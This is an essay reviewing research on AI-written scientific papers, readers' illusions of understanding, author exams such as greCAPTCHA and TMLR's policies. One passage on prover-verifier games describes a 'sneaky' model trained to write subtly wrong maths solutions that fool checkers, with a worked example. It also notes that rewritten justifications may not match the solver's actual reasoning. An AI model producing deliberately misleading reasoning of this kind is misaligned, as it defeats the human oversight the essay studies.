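Experts may also interpret their confusion differently from novices. A specialist who can't follow an abstract in their own field has good reason to blame the abstract. A novice may assume that the subject is beyond them, or that an unfamiliar term fills a gap in the explanation, as readers did in Cruz and Lombrozo's jargon experiments. An obscure paper might therefore make an expert suspicious but impress a novice, although no experiment has compared experts and novices on AI-written papers.

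However, these reports can miss AI-written papers that were clear, because editors and chairs remember the ones that confused them. They may have taken a clear paper for a person's work, or thought they understood one that was clear but empty, and neither kind would add to AI's reputation for opaque prose. People write opaque papers too. By standard readability formulas, NeurIPS abstracts have become harder to read since the late 1980s.

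Confusion prevents overconfidence, but it helps a reader find mistakes only if the faulty parts are more confusing than the sound ones. Nguyen complained that the alarm paper read the same throughout, so nothing stood out as important. A reader equally unsure of every claim in such a paper doesn't know which to check.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) announced on 28 August 2026 that it would put more emphasis on clear writing. Its *Acceptance Criteria* now include whether a paper communicates its findings clearly to the journal's "(human)" audience. Reviewers should count poor presentation against a paper when it materially impedes their understanding of the work and its relevance. A paper with potentially useful findings still fails if readers can't determine what problem it addresses or how the experiments worked. According to the criteria, a paper fully generated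 by current AI systems, with little or no human involvement, is unlikely to pass.

This rule is sensible because it makes clarity the author's job. Without it, a conscientious reviewer might spend hours trying to reconstruct an argument that was never there. A TMLR editor who interviewed people about their own submissions found that some of them couldn't have supplied the argument either. TMLR also requires reviewers to read the paper and form their own understanding of it, though they may use language models for tasks such as looking up notation.

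TMLR's standard includes clarity, but its most important criterion is soundness, meaning that accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. Since July 2026, the journal has been experimenting with adding an AI-generated review that assesses only soundness to the usual human reviews of each submission. That seems a reasonable use of AI, since the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations identified many of the same faults as the experts. But a human reviewer who relies on the AI to assess soundness could mistakenly believe they had checked the evidence themselves.

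### If the writing improves and the research doesn't

Rejecting unclear papers screens out AI-written ones only while most of them are badly written. In a made-up example, a journal receives 100 weak AI-written papers. Editors reject 70 as unclear, and reviewers reject 80% of the remaining 30, so 6 get through. If language models then learn to write more clearly, editors might reject only 10 of 100 as unclear. Reviewers who still reject 80% of the rest would let 18 through, and they would have to read 90 of these papers instead of 30.

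*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer-review reports. It found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and the quality of papers, and had led to an influx of papers with complex language and underwhelming substance. An editor who had learned to associate sophisticated prose with good research would now be misled by it. Clear prose could also become an unreliable sign of quality, especially if journals reward it and authors ask their models for it.

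Experts do respond to better writing. In *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), two professional editors revised each of 30 papers by economics PhD students, spending about six hours per paper and asking the students to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists with doctorates then each judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing that any had been edited.

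The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher in overall quality, a small effect. They were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference. The gains were largest for papers whose original versions were poorly written. The research was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from its presentation.

The higher ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. Good research in bad prose may get less credit than it deserves, and the editing may have helped the economists recognize the quality of the research. Feld and colleagues also cite an experiment in which clearer abstracts improved undergraduates' comprehension as well as their confidence. But the economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to a journal editor's first look than to a full review. With more time, they might have relied less on the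 writing.

The PhD students' papers weren't chosen for being weak, so this experiment can't show whether clear writing would help a bad paper or expose its flaws. Researchers could test this better by combining the experiment with Schroter's design. They could plant errors in a set of papers, give each reviewer either a clear or an obscure version, and ask the reviewers what share of the errors they thought they had found. Clear writing would protect reviewers if those given clear versions found more of the errors and didn't overestimate their share by more than the others did.

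The result would probably depend on the kind of error. Clear prose makes a bad inference easier to see when it is stated. If the alarm paper had said plainly, "We tried a few signals and none worked, so none can," Nguyen could have rejected the argument in a minute. But clear prose doesn't help readers notice what the author has left out, such as where the lie-detection paper's test lies came from. An expert might still think to ask, but they would no longer feel that something was missing as they read.

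## Can questioning show whether someone understands a paper?

Questioning can show a good deal about whether someone understands a paper, especially if the questions ask for reasons that the paper doesn't give. In August 2026, a journal editor questioned seven authors about their own submissions, and only one could answer everything. An automated exam published the next month distinguished researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones fairly well. But an author can answer every question about a paper and still have missed a serious error in it. Some people who know their paper well also get poor marks.

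Both tests questioned authors rather than readers, but they are still relevant to AI-written explanations. An author who had a language model write their paper is in much the same position as a reader, because they have a finished text but didn't do the reasoning behind it.

### Seven authors meet an editor

The editor was Nihar Shah, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the editors-in-chief of TMLR, the journal that now puts more emphasis on clear writing. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shah spent two weeks on editorial duty and during that time informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. Shah sent the authors a short message saying that an editor would like to talk to them to understand the paper better before it went to reviewers.

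One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and one made an appointment but didn't turn up. For the other seven papers, Shah met the authors, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most had written their papers alone. Shah asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about particular formulas, theoretical results and experimental choices.

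Only one author answered everything. Three could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details. The remaining three, all sole authors, failed the basic questions. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract. TMLR likewise reports on its blog that most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

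The author who answered every question had still made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah found the error while reading the paper, and the author later acknowledged it. TMLR rejected all ten papers but allowed this author to resubmit after correcting the error or narrowing the conclusion. Someone can understand a result and still be wrong about it, so good answers about a paper can't replace checking the paper.

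Conversation can also reveal faults that aren't visible in a paper. While explaining an analysis, another author unwittingly described p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Papers normally report only the final version of an analysis, so a reader may be unable to tell how many versions came before it.

These seven conversations can't be used to estimate how many authors don't understand their papers. Shah chose non-randomly from papers already headed for rejection and did not interview anyone with a stronger paper for comparison. The three authors who never met Shah may have understood their papers even less, or may have been busy. Still, papers headed for rejection are no longer a small minority at TMLR. According to 机器之心, the journal now rejects about 53% of submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023.

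The interviews also can't show how many of the authors had an illusion of understanding, because someone who has let a language model write a paper may know that they don't understand it. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask authors beforehand how well they expected to answer.

Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent Shah written answers. Pangram's detector classified both messages as entirely AI-written. The detector can be wrong, but the episode shows the weakness of letting people answer at home. A language model may have written a good answer, in which case the answer isn't evidence that the author understands the paper.

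Live questioning avoids this problem, but it is slow. 机器之心 reports that Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours on each. Shah spent some of that time learning new concepts, and used a language model to help understand the papers. An editor can't do this for every submission to a journal where submissions tripled from one year to the next.

### The capacity to verify

In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), including Shah, propose an automated exam for the same purpose. The name combines the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, with the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to distinguish people from bots. The exam is for authors who may have used AI, but it doesn't try to detect whether they did.

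It is meant to measure what Payan and colleagues call the capacity to verify, which is the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions to a paper. This capacity consists of comprehension, which is understanding the content and what it is based on, and justification, which is being able to explain and evaluate the choices behind the work.

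Someone may be able to verify a paper without having done so. Payan and colleagues say that a good result wouldn't show that an author had checked the paper or that the paper was correct. A knowledgeable author could even have invented the data. The author who answered all of Shah's questions was probably able to verify the paper but had still missed the error.

Likewise, a reader with the capacity to verify the lie-detection paper could judge whether its test supports the 95% figure, even without having run the classifier. Other readers can only take the figure on trust, however clearly the paper explains it.

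### Four types of question

To set an exam, an administrator uploads the paper with a statement of what the author contributed to it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the questions, and the system prepares a marking guide for each one. An automated grader scores every answer from 0 to 100. Payan and colleagues used four types of question:

- Planted-error questions are multiple choice. The person has to pick out what the paper reports from several plausible alternatives. One example asks which of four ethical concerns, such as privacy or fairness, had a particular reliability score.
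- Unstated-rationale questions ask for the reason behind a choice that the paper doesn't explain. In one study, participants saw two scenarios without sensing technology before four with it, and the researchers randomised the order only within each set. The question asks what supports this fixed order and what it costs.
- Background-knowledge questions ask for an explanation of a concept that the paper uses but doesn't define, and why it matters there. An example is the Mann-Whitney procedure, a statistical test that compares two groups by ranking their results.
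- Failure-mode questions ask for a realistic condition under which the method or main finding would hold up less well, and why. For a paper that reported a preference for computer-generated hints over a teacher's help, the question asks when the preference might weaken or reverse.

In a planted-error question, the errors are in the wrong answer options, and the paper is unchanged. This makes the task much easier than the one Schroter and colleagues gave medical reviewers, who had to find errors in the papers themselves.

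For the lie-detection paper, a planted-error question might be "Did the classifier flag 95% or 92% of lies?" An unstated-rationale question might be "Why did the researchers use a small classifier instead of training a larger one?" A background question might be "What is a model's internal activity?" The colleague's question about when the method would fail was a failure-mode question.

People take the exam with the paper open, so Payan and colleagues tried to rule out answers that could be copied from it. They instructed GPT-5.6 Sol not to ask for definitions that appear in the paper or for limitations that the paper admits. On failure-mode questions, people get no points for remarks that would fit almost any study, such as that the sample was small. On background questions, a correct definition earns up to 70 points, and the other 30 are for connecting the concept to the paper. Fluent or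 confident writing earns nothing, which is sensible because fluency can mislead examiners as well as readers of explanations.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar papers

Payan and colleagues tested the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students and postdocs in computing and cognitive science. Each answered eight questions, two of each type, about a paper they had helped to write, and eight about an unfamiliar paper emailed to them the day before. They had 15 minutes per paper, and the order of the two papers varied. None of them knew the exact purpose of the exam in advance.

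| Type of question | Average score, own paper | Average score, unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error (multiple choice) | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Unstated rationale | 36.8 | 14.5 |
| Background knowledge | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Failure mode | 34.5 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 49.7 | 27.2 |

Payan and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90 for how well the scores separate the two kinds of paper. This means that a randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper will score higher than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The calculation is the same as the one for resolution, with exam scores in place of confidence ratings.

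The multiple-choice questions contributed almost nothing to this result. Alone, they had an AUC of 0.595, and leaving them out raised the exam's AUC to 0.934. Several participants pointed out that they could find the answers by searching the document. Authors' small advantage on these questions came mainly from answering more of them. On the questions they answered, authors got 88% right for their own papers and 86% right for unfamiliar ones.

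So someone can find the facts in a paper almost as well as its author without understanding it. A reader who had only skimmed an AI-written summary would score high on a test of such questions if they had the paper in front of them. The failure-mode questions were much harder for outsiders. About 81% of their answers scored zero, counting questions they skipped or ran out of time for, compared with 40% of the authors' answers.

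Part of the gap between the two columns comes from how GPT-5.6 Sol chose its questions. For people's own papers, it used what they said they had contributed, so it could concentrate on the parts they knew best, whereas for unfamiliar papers it treated them as if they had done all the work. That is reasonable for an exam on authorship, but people's scores on their own papers don't show how well they understood the parts they hadn't contributed to.

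### Does knowing the field help?

About half the participants got an unfamiliar paper from their own field, and the rest got one from a distant field. Payan and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. They take this as a sign that the exam measures knowledge of a particular paper and is not just a "field detector".

The evidence for this is weak. People who got a paper from their own field scored about three points higher on average, but the true difference could plausibly range from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 13 points. Payan and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough because the same participants showed clear differences between their own papers and unfamiliar ones. But those differences averaged 22 points and came from comparing each person with themselves. A smaller difference between two groups of about 15 people would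 be much harder to detect.

Knowledge of the field seemed to help with background questions. Experience from elsewhere can also help. A professor with more than 50 publications hadn't looked at an assigned medical-physics paper beforehand but remembered enough from undergraduate work to score 55 on the background questions. One participant thought that someone who understood the field "extremely well" could do well even without knowing the paper. The results can't rule that out, because most participants were early in their careers.

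### An AI's walk-through and five minutes' reading

The most suggestive result for readers of AI-written explanations comes from one participant in a study by Payan and colleagues. This person prepared for ten minutes by having an AI take them through all of the unfamiliar paper. They scored 1.3 out of 100 on that paper, compared with 51 on their own paper.

Lack of time or effort may explain part of this participant's low score. The overall score averages eight questions, two of them multiple choice, so a single correct choice would have been worth 12.5 points. The participant must therefore have got both multiple-choice questions wrong or left them unanswered, although the answers were in the open document and people in general got 71% of such questions right on unfamiliar papers. Nobody knows what the AI told this person, or how they would have done without it, so the score doesn't demonstrate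 that AI explanations fail to produce understanding.

Another participant spent five minutes on an unfamiliar paper and scored 50.6, nearly as high as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. They recognised the subject as relevant to their research. On the failure-mode questions, they averaged 76 for the unfamiliar paper and 45 for their own. Someone who knows the area may quickly see where a method would fail, and may find this easier with another person's work than with their own.

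These cases show that a short preparation can end in almost complete failure or in a score as good as an author's. They don't show whether the AI caused the failure, because the two participants differed in much more than their use of AI, and the study did not randomly assign readers to AI explanations or ordinary reading. The study also collected no confidence ratings. The participant with the AI's walk-through had a serious illusion of understanding if they expected to score 60, but almost none if they expected to score 5.

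Of the 31 participants, 19 reported spending five minutes or less on the unfamiliar paper, including nine who didn't look at it at all. Their $30 payment didn't depend on their scores, so they had little reason to prepare. The AUC of 0.90 therefore measures how well the exam separates authors from people who have at most glanced at a paper. The exam might be much worse at separating authors from people who had studied the paper for a day, with or without an AI's help.

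Researchers could adapt the exam to test AI-written explanations directly. One group would read a paper while another read an AI's explanation of it for the same length of time. Everyone would then predict their score and answer only free-response questions. The gap between predicted and actual scores could exaggerate overconfidence, because the exam's grader was very strict. Participants averaged only about 38 on free-response questions about their own papers, so if they had predicted 70, much of the gap might have come from the grading. Comparing the two groups' gaps would be safer than interpreting either one alone, since the same grader would mark both.

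### Authors who failed on their own papers

Anyone who uses the exam to make decisions has to choose a pass mark. Payan and colleagues estimate that the lowest achievable false-positive rate, the share of authors wrongly classified as not having written the paper, was around 20%. They compare this favourably with peer review, where experts disagree about which of two papers is better between a quarter and a third of the time. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because reviewers who disagree about a ranking aren't questioning whether either author understands their own work.

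Payan and colleagues attribute these mistakes mainly to the marking guides, and most participants complained about the marking. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail the system required. Sixteen disagreed with some of their marks, while 8 expressed agreement with them. One participant didn't know whether to write for a first-year student or for a professor who knew the paper. Another, whose answer about something they had devised didn't match the marking guide, protested, "I made this up myself, I made this myself!" But people with low marks have a motive to blame the grader, and Payan and colleagues relied on interviews instead of having experts re-mark the answers.

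But the marks also suggest that the grader was too strict. None of the 124 answers to unstated-rationale questions received full marks, although the paper's authors had written half of them. The paper doesn't give the reason for the choice these questions ask about, so the system has to work out for itself what a good reason would be. An author whose real reason was practical, such as a deadline or a broken machine, could answer truthfully and still lose marks.

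Other low scores came from the conditions of the exam:

- Three participants ran out of time on their own papers and averaged 10.4. One participant spent half the time on the first question.
- Three got questions about parts of the paper that a co-author had done. One of them had implemented the method without knowing why the team had chosen some of the measures.
- Some worried that the exam partly tested typing, English or how efficiently a person can search a PDF, which would be unfair to people with disabilities and to those who aren't native speakers of English.

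Age was not always a handicap. The professor said they hadn't read their own paper in 12 years, but scored 58.6 on it.

Some authors did badly because they didn't understand part of their paper. One had relied on a mentor for the statistics and scored zero on the background questions. Another scored 17.5 and said that researchers in their position use standard statistical methods without always knowing why. Payan and colleagues reasonably regard these low scores as correct, but they calculate the false-positive rate as if every author should pass. If the exam is meant to measure understanding rather than authorship, it may have been right to fail some of the 20%.

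Questioning can also make someone who understands a paper appear not to. Three junior participants scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one, and Payan and colleagues say that this probably shows a real lack of understanding. That seems too confident. The grader rejected one participant's answer about their own invention, another spent half the time on a single question, and the third had left the field and lost marks to a typing error.

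A wrong mark can also affect how competent people feel. A postdoc spent half an hour reading an unfamiliar paper close to their own work, suspected that it had serious flaws, and then scored 8.4 on the exam about it. They wondered, "Am I misunderstanding my field?" and hesitated to trust their criticism of the paper. This resembles the general loss of confidence in Meyers's experiments. If the paper was flawed, the exam made the postdoc doubt a correct judgment, which is the opposite error to an illusion of understanding.

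### TMLR's plan for 2027

According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), published on 1 December, the journal will select some submissions from January 2027 and require their authors to take a greCAPTCHA interview before the papers can go to full review. The journal wants to find out whether authors can take responsibility for their papers, since some now submit work they have hardly read or understood. Shah is an editor-in-chief of TMLR and helped develop the system, so an outside evaluation would be especially useful.

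Testing only some papers is wise if the editors choose them well. Suppose that 20% of authors who understand their papers fail the exam, as does everyone who doesn't. If a journal tests 100 authors, 90 of whom understand their papers, 28 people fail, including 18 who understand their papers. If editors instead test 100 doubtful cases, only 50 of whom understand their papers, 60 people fail, including 10 who understand their papers. The share of failures that are wrong drops from 64% to 17%, although the exam is no more accurate.

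Even then, 10 competent authors would fail. Payan and colleagues say that a poor result doesn't by itself show that an author lacks the capacity to verify, and that journals shouldn't treat it as proof that the author broke the rules. They want people to oversee important decisions and authors to be able to contest them. They also recommend dropping the multiple-choice questions, allowing more time, stating how much detail an answer needs and accepting correct answers that the marking guide didn't anticipate. Five participants suggested adding a middle outcome between pass and fail that would lead to additional screening. A short conversation like Shah's would suit that group, and would take far less editorial time than interviewing everyone.

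Authors whose publication depends on the result will prepare much harder than the participants did. Payan and colleagues have published the code and instructions that generate the questions, so authors could practise on exams about their own papers. Some would learn what they should have known before submitting, which would be a good outcome even if an AI had written the paper. Others might memorise a language model's answers to the most likely questions. With only two questions of each type, the exam could easily fail to distinguish the two groups. An interviewer who can follow up an answer with a new case has a better chance of telling them apart.

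## What helps readers notice what they have not understood?

In one experiment, students who applied a physics video's explanation to new examples became less sure that they understood it, but scored no higher on a test. There is better evidence that people learn more when they explain a text to themselves or recall it from memory. Recalling texts after a delay also helps them tell which ones they have understood. Improving articles or making AI reasoning easier to check requires less effort from readers, but the main studies of these approaches did not measure readers' confidence.

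### A task after the explanation

*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments with trainee primary-school teachers at a German university. All the students watched a 7.5-minute video explaining that energy can change form and move from place to place, that some of it becomes less useful along the way, and that the total stays the same. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

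In the first experiment, half the participants, chosen at random, spent 30 minutes applying these four ideas to a car driving uphill and a wind turbine powering a lamp. They then rated their understanding again and took a multiple-choice test. The other half took the test right after their first rating. The task lowered the average rating from 3.60 to 3.30, a medium-sized drop, but the group that did it scored 49% on the test, compared with 50% for the other group. The hard-to-read font also reduced confidence without measurably improving learning.

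It's less clear that the lower ratings were more accurate. Ratings correlated with test scores at 0.36 in the task group and 0.21 in the other group, which Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take as a sign that the task group judged their understanding more accurately. With about 90 students per group, this difference could easily be chance. Some of the rating statements also changed, such as "the video was easy to understand", which became "the task was easy to understand". Students who found the task hard could therefore have given lower ratings while still believing that they understood energy.

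The second experiment added an easier task, in which students repeated the four ideas using the video's own examples, such as a bicycle lamp.

| | Rating after video (of 5) | Rating after task (of 5) | Test a month earlier | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 3.57 | 3.21 | 41% | 57% |
| Video's examples | 3.70 | 3.53 | 44% | 60% |
| Video only | 3.57 | – | 29% | 49% |

Applying the ideas to new examples lowered students' confidence more than repeating them did. But the groups given these tasks improved by 16 points, while the group that only watched the video improved by 20. This gives no sign that the tasks helped, though it doesn't show they were useless, because the video-only students started lower and had more room to improve.

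Fewer than 50 of these students took part in a follow-up a month later. Their self-ratings now correlated with test scores at 0.50 among those who had done either task, and at 0.03 among those who had only watched the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer suggest that people may need time to form a realistic view of what they know. That is plausible, but the video-only group had 17 students, too few to establish it. Those students also gave themselves the lowest ratings, 2.49 on average, which does not seem like a lasting illusion. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer explain the low ratings by saying these students had known more beforehand, but the paper's figures show that they had known less.

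The task took four times as long as the video. Students could rewatch the video while they worked, but no one corrected their answers before the test. A student who misapplied an idea may or may not have become less confident, but would still have misunderstood it.

### Explaining, recalling and predicting

Self-explanation is stopping while reading to work out what each part means and why it follows. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues had one group of schoolchildren do this for every sentence of a passage about blood circulation, while another group read the passage twice. The group that explained the passage improved more. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 such comparisons, Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that self-explanation improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations.

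Explaining can also correct readers' confidence, as it did in the zipper experiments. Writing their own explanations made Cruz and Lombrozo's readers less satisfied with empty jargon. Explaining takes longer than reading, though, and some of the benefit may come from the extra time. It fails when a reader comes up with an explanation that is wrong but satisfying, because nothing in the exercise corrects the mistake.

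Recalling a text from memory doesn't have to take longer than rereading it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered slightly more. A week later, they remembered 42% of the passage, while the others remembered 56%. In a second experiment, students who had only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it, but they remembered the least after a week. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Olusola Adesope and colleagues estimated the advantage of practice tests over restudying at 0.51 standard deviations.

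Recalling a text is a better check on understanding after a delay than immediately after reading. In 2003, Keith Thiede and colleagues had students read six texts and write five keywords for each, either right after each text or after reading all six. Students who waited were much better at judging which texts they had understood. They then made better choices about what to reread and did better on a later test. A likely reason is that the wording is still fresh right after reading, so even a poorly understood text is easy to recall.

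However, recall only tests whether readers remember what was in the text. Someone who has read the exaggerated claim that the lie detector "catches 95% of AI lies" can recall it perfectly a week later without noticing that it is exaggerated.

Predicting a result before reading about it takes a minute or two. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Kyle St. Hilaire and colleagues, trying to answer questions before learning the answers improved later memory by 0.54 standard deviations for the information the questions covered, but by only 0.04 for everything else. So a reader who guesses only the headline figure will probably remember that figure and little more. Guessing when the method will fail would be more useful. Writing the guess down also makes it harder to believe afterwards that the result had been obvious.

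### Articles chosen for what readers learn

A writer can also test which version of a text teaches people the most. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) did this for science news in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*. Readers answered six questions about a topic, read about it, and answered the same questions again from memory. The gain is the second score minus the first.

The first comparison tested three formats with 30 science and engineering undergraduates, who scored around 21% before reading. Scores rose to 80% after a news article, 75% after the paper's abstract and 49% after a post on X. Average reading times were 168, 92 and 36 seconds, respectively. The difference in scores between news articles and abstracts could be due to chance, so the abstract taught about as much in little more than half the time. However, the abstract had an advantage because a language model had written the questions from it.

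Soós and colleagues then built a simulated reader, so that they could compare many AI-written articles cheaply. It is a language model that plays a hurried college student. It reads an article, keeps a short summary as its memory, and answers from that. They trained a small model on the articles from which the simulated readers had learned something. Its main rival was a system that drafted an article and then edited it. People read articles by both systems on 20 topics, with these results:

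| | Score before | Score after | Gain | Average share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and edit | 41.0% | 85.5% | 44.6 points | 71.9% |
| Trained on articles chosen for learning | 42.4% | 88.1% | 45.7 points | 77.7% |

The share of possible gain accounts for what readers already knew. A reader who goes from 40% to 88% has gained 48 of a possible 60 points, or 80%. By this measure the new articles did better, though the difference was only just larger than chance would explain. The difference in raw gain was about one point and could well be due to chance. About half of the new articles' lead in the final scores existed before anyone read them.

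That is a small improvement, but readers preferred the new articles in 87% of side-by-side comparisons. Readers' preferences are therefore a poor measure of how much more one article teaches than another.

Soós and colleagues' examples are more useful to a writer than their averages. The better articles kept negative findings. One reported that eruptions at Yellowstone in one period produced no rock intermediate between basalt and rhyolite, while the weaker article discussed both rocks but omitted this finding. The better articles also explained what the numbers implied and described mechanisms in full. One explained that the ancient cores of continents rose above the sea because molten rock had built thick, light crust and buoyant roots beneath it, while the weaker article left out the roots.

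This remedy only requires readers to read the article, but it can fail because it favours whatever the questions cover. The rules did not allow questions about how researchers had done a study. An article about the lie detector could therefore get an excellent score without mentioning that the test lies came from the same collection as the training lies. Readers had also seen the questions in advance, so they knew what to look for and probably learned less about everything else. Soós and colleagues did not ask readers how confident they were.

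### Reasoning that weaker checkers can follow

Another approach is to train the AI that solves a problem to show its reasoning in a form that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

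The researchers addressed this problem by training two models, a prover and a much smaller verifier, in a game. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is rewarded for writing solutions that the verifier rates highly. These solutions must be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and incorrect when it is in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on the latest solutions of both kinds, and the game repeats. As the verifier gets better at detecting errors, the helpful prover needs to write solutions with sound steps.

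In the main test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

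The game also produces a model that is good at making subtle mistakes. One sneaky solution correctly added up 1,150 square feet of wall and divided by 400, the number of square feet a gallon of paint covers, but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Ten people in a pilot study found such solutions harder to spot in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order, so tiredness may have contributed.

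Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. They used one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution for a verifier, keeping the same answer. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver's originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method, which uses one model for both tasks. The models were small and old, and they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriter may also give a tidy justification that differs from how the solver reached its answer.

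Without such training, capable models don't reliably leave usable reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models had a weak tendency to leave less helpful traces. The most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness, and the third most accurate ranked first. The readers were again models, so the ranking might differ for people.

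Checkable reasoning saves readers time, and 45 seconds was often enough to check a solution to a school maths problem. But judging that a solution is correct is different from understanding it, and Kirchner and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain a solution or apply it to a new problem. Their method also needs problems with known answers, which new research usually lacks. A reader can question the model instead, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people can misjudge even a check that someone has set out for them, and that an honest model can fail to answer a fair question adequately.

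### An AI that asks the questions

VivaBuddy, a prototype from the University of Technology Sydney, uses AI to question students about their own writing. According to the university's *Coauthorship Integrity*, it asks questions of several types and difficulties, gives feedback at the end and then offers a conversation. Educators thought it promising, but students had not yet evaluated it. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which describes a similar system, rightly says that only an independent measure of learning could show whether students improve.

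An oral exam system at New York University has had more use. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, report that their students handed in thoughtful written work, but many could not explain a single decision in it when questioned in class. So they had an AI give the final exam aloud, with questions about each student's project and a business case. Three language models graded each transcript independently, then read one another's reasons and revised their scores. Exams averaged 22 minutes for the 36 students in the first class and 30 minutes for the 37 in the second. Grading cost less than a dollar per student. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) points out that the hours human examiners need grow with the number of students.

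In surveys, 70% of respondents in the first class and 66% in the second agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding, but nobody has formally compared the grades with blind marking by experts. Most respondents also found the exam more stressful than a written one (83% in the first class and 63% in the second).

The questioning did help the teachers find a particular gap. The first class averaged 3.39 out of 4 on defining a problem but only 1.94 on designing experiments, and the teachers realised they had given experimental design too little time. They taught it more thoroughly, and the next class averaged 2.70. The students and parts of the exam had changed too, so better teaching may not explain the whole rise. Still, people can work out what to study from a low score on one topic, but not from a general loss of confidence.

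The AI examiner also made mistakes that a student could take for their own:

- In the first class, 31% of its questioning turns contained two or more separate questions. An automatic check reduced this to 11% in the second.
- When students asked it to repeat a question, it often reworded it and so changed what it was asking.
- It interrupted students who were thinking to ask whether they were still there. Waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 did not solve this.

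A student who loses track after an interruption may wrongly conclude that they don't understand the subject. One student whose first language was not English knew the material but struggled to express it under pressure.

### When one AI writes both the explanation and the quiz

Quizzes fail in a worse way when the AI that writes them also wrote the explanation. Suppose a chatbot summarises the lie-detection paper but leaves out where the lies used to test the detector came from. The reader asks it for a quiz, and it writes ten questions about the points in its summary. The reader gets all ten right, which seems to confirm their feeling that they understood the paper, but they still don't know when the detector would fail.

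If an AI leaves a point out of a summary as unimportant, its quiz will probably omit that point too, even if neither contains a false statement. Generating the quiz in a new session that has only the full paper is safer, because the questions can then cover points the summary omitted. Using a different model may be safer still, but models can share the same tendencies, and neither method reliably produces questions about what the paper itself leaves out. Readers can reduce the risk by choosing some of the questions themselves before they see the summary.

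### A procedure for reading one paper

Nobody has tested the following steps as a sequence, and most of the evidence for them comes from studies of students. They add perhaps half an hour to the reading, so they suit papers that the reader intends to rely on.

1. **Write down a prediction and two questions before reading.** One question should be when the method would fail. Guessing helps people learn what they were asked about and almost nothing else, so the choice of questions matters.
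2. **Read the abstract before any AI summary.** Soós and colleagues' readers learned about as much from abstracts as from longer news articles. If a summary is still necessary, ask it for negative findings, exact numbers, the mechanism and the case against the result. Arguments on both sides showed some promise in helping readers reject wrong answers.
3. **Do something else, then write from memory what the paper found and why.** Practice at recall improves later memory, and the delay made Thiede's students better judges of what they had understood.
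4. **Predict how well the next step will go, then apply the result to a case the paper doesn't cover.** New examples lowered confidence more than familiar ones in Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's second experiment, and questions about when a method fails were among the hardest for outsiders in the greCAPTCHA exam. The written prediction shows whether the reader was overconfident.
5. **Check the answers against the paper itself.** Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's students had no one to correct their answers and learned no more than students who had skipped the task. If the paper doesn't settle a question, ask someone who knows the field. An editor's follow-up questions exposed gaps that several authors' finished papers had hidden.

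## Is a checked proof enough without an explanation people can follow?

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, which is often enough for people to use it, but it doesn't show why the theorem is true or where else the method would work. Mathematicians rarely had to separate knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why, because for most of history they could check a proof only by following its reasoning, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. In November 2026, software confirmed a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, although the proof's author admitted that he didn't fully understand it.

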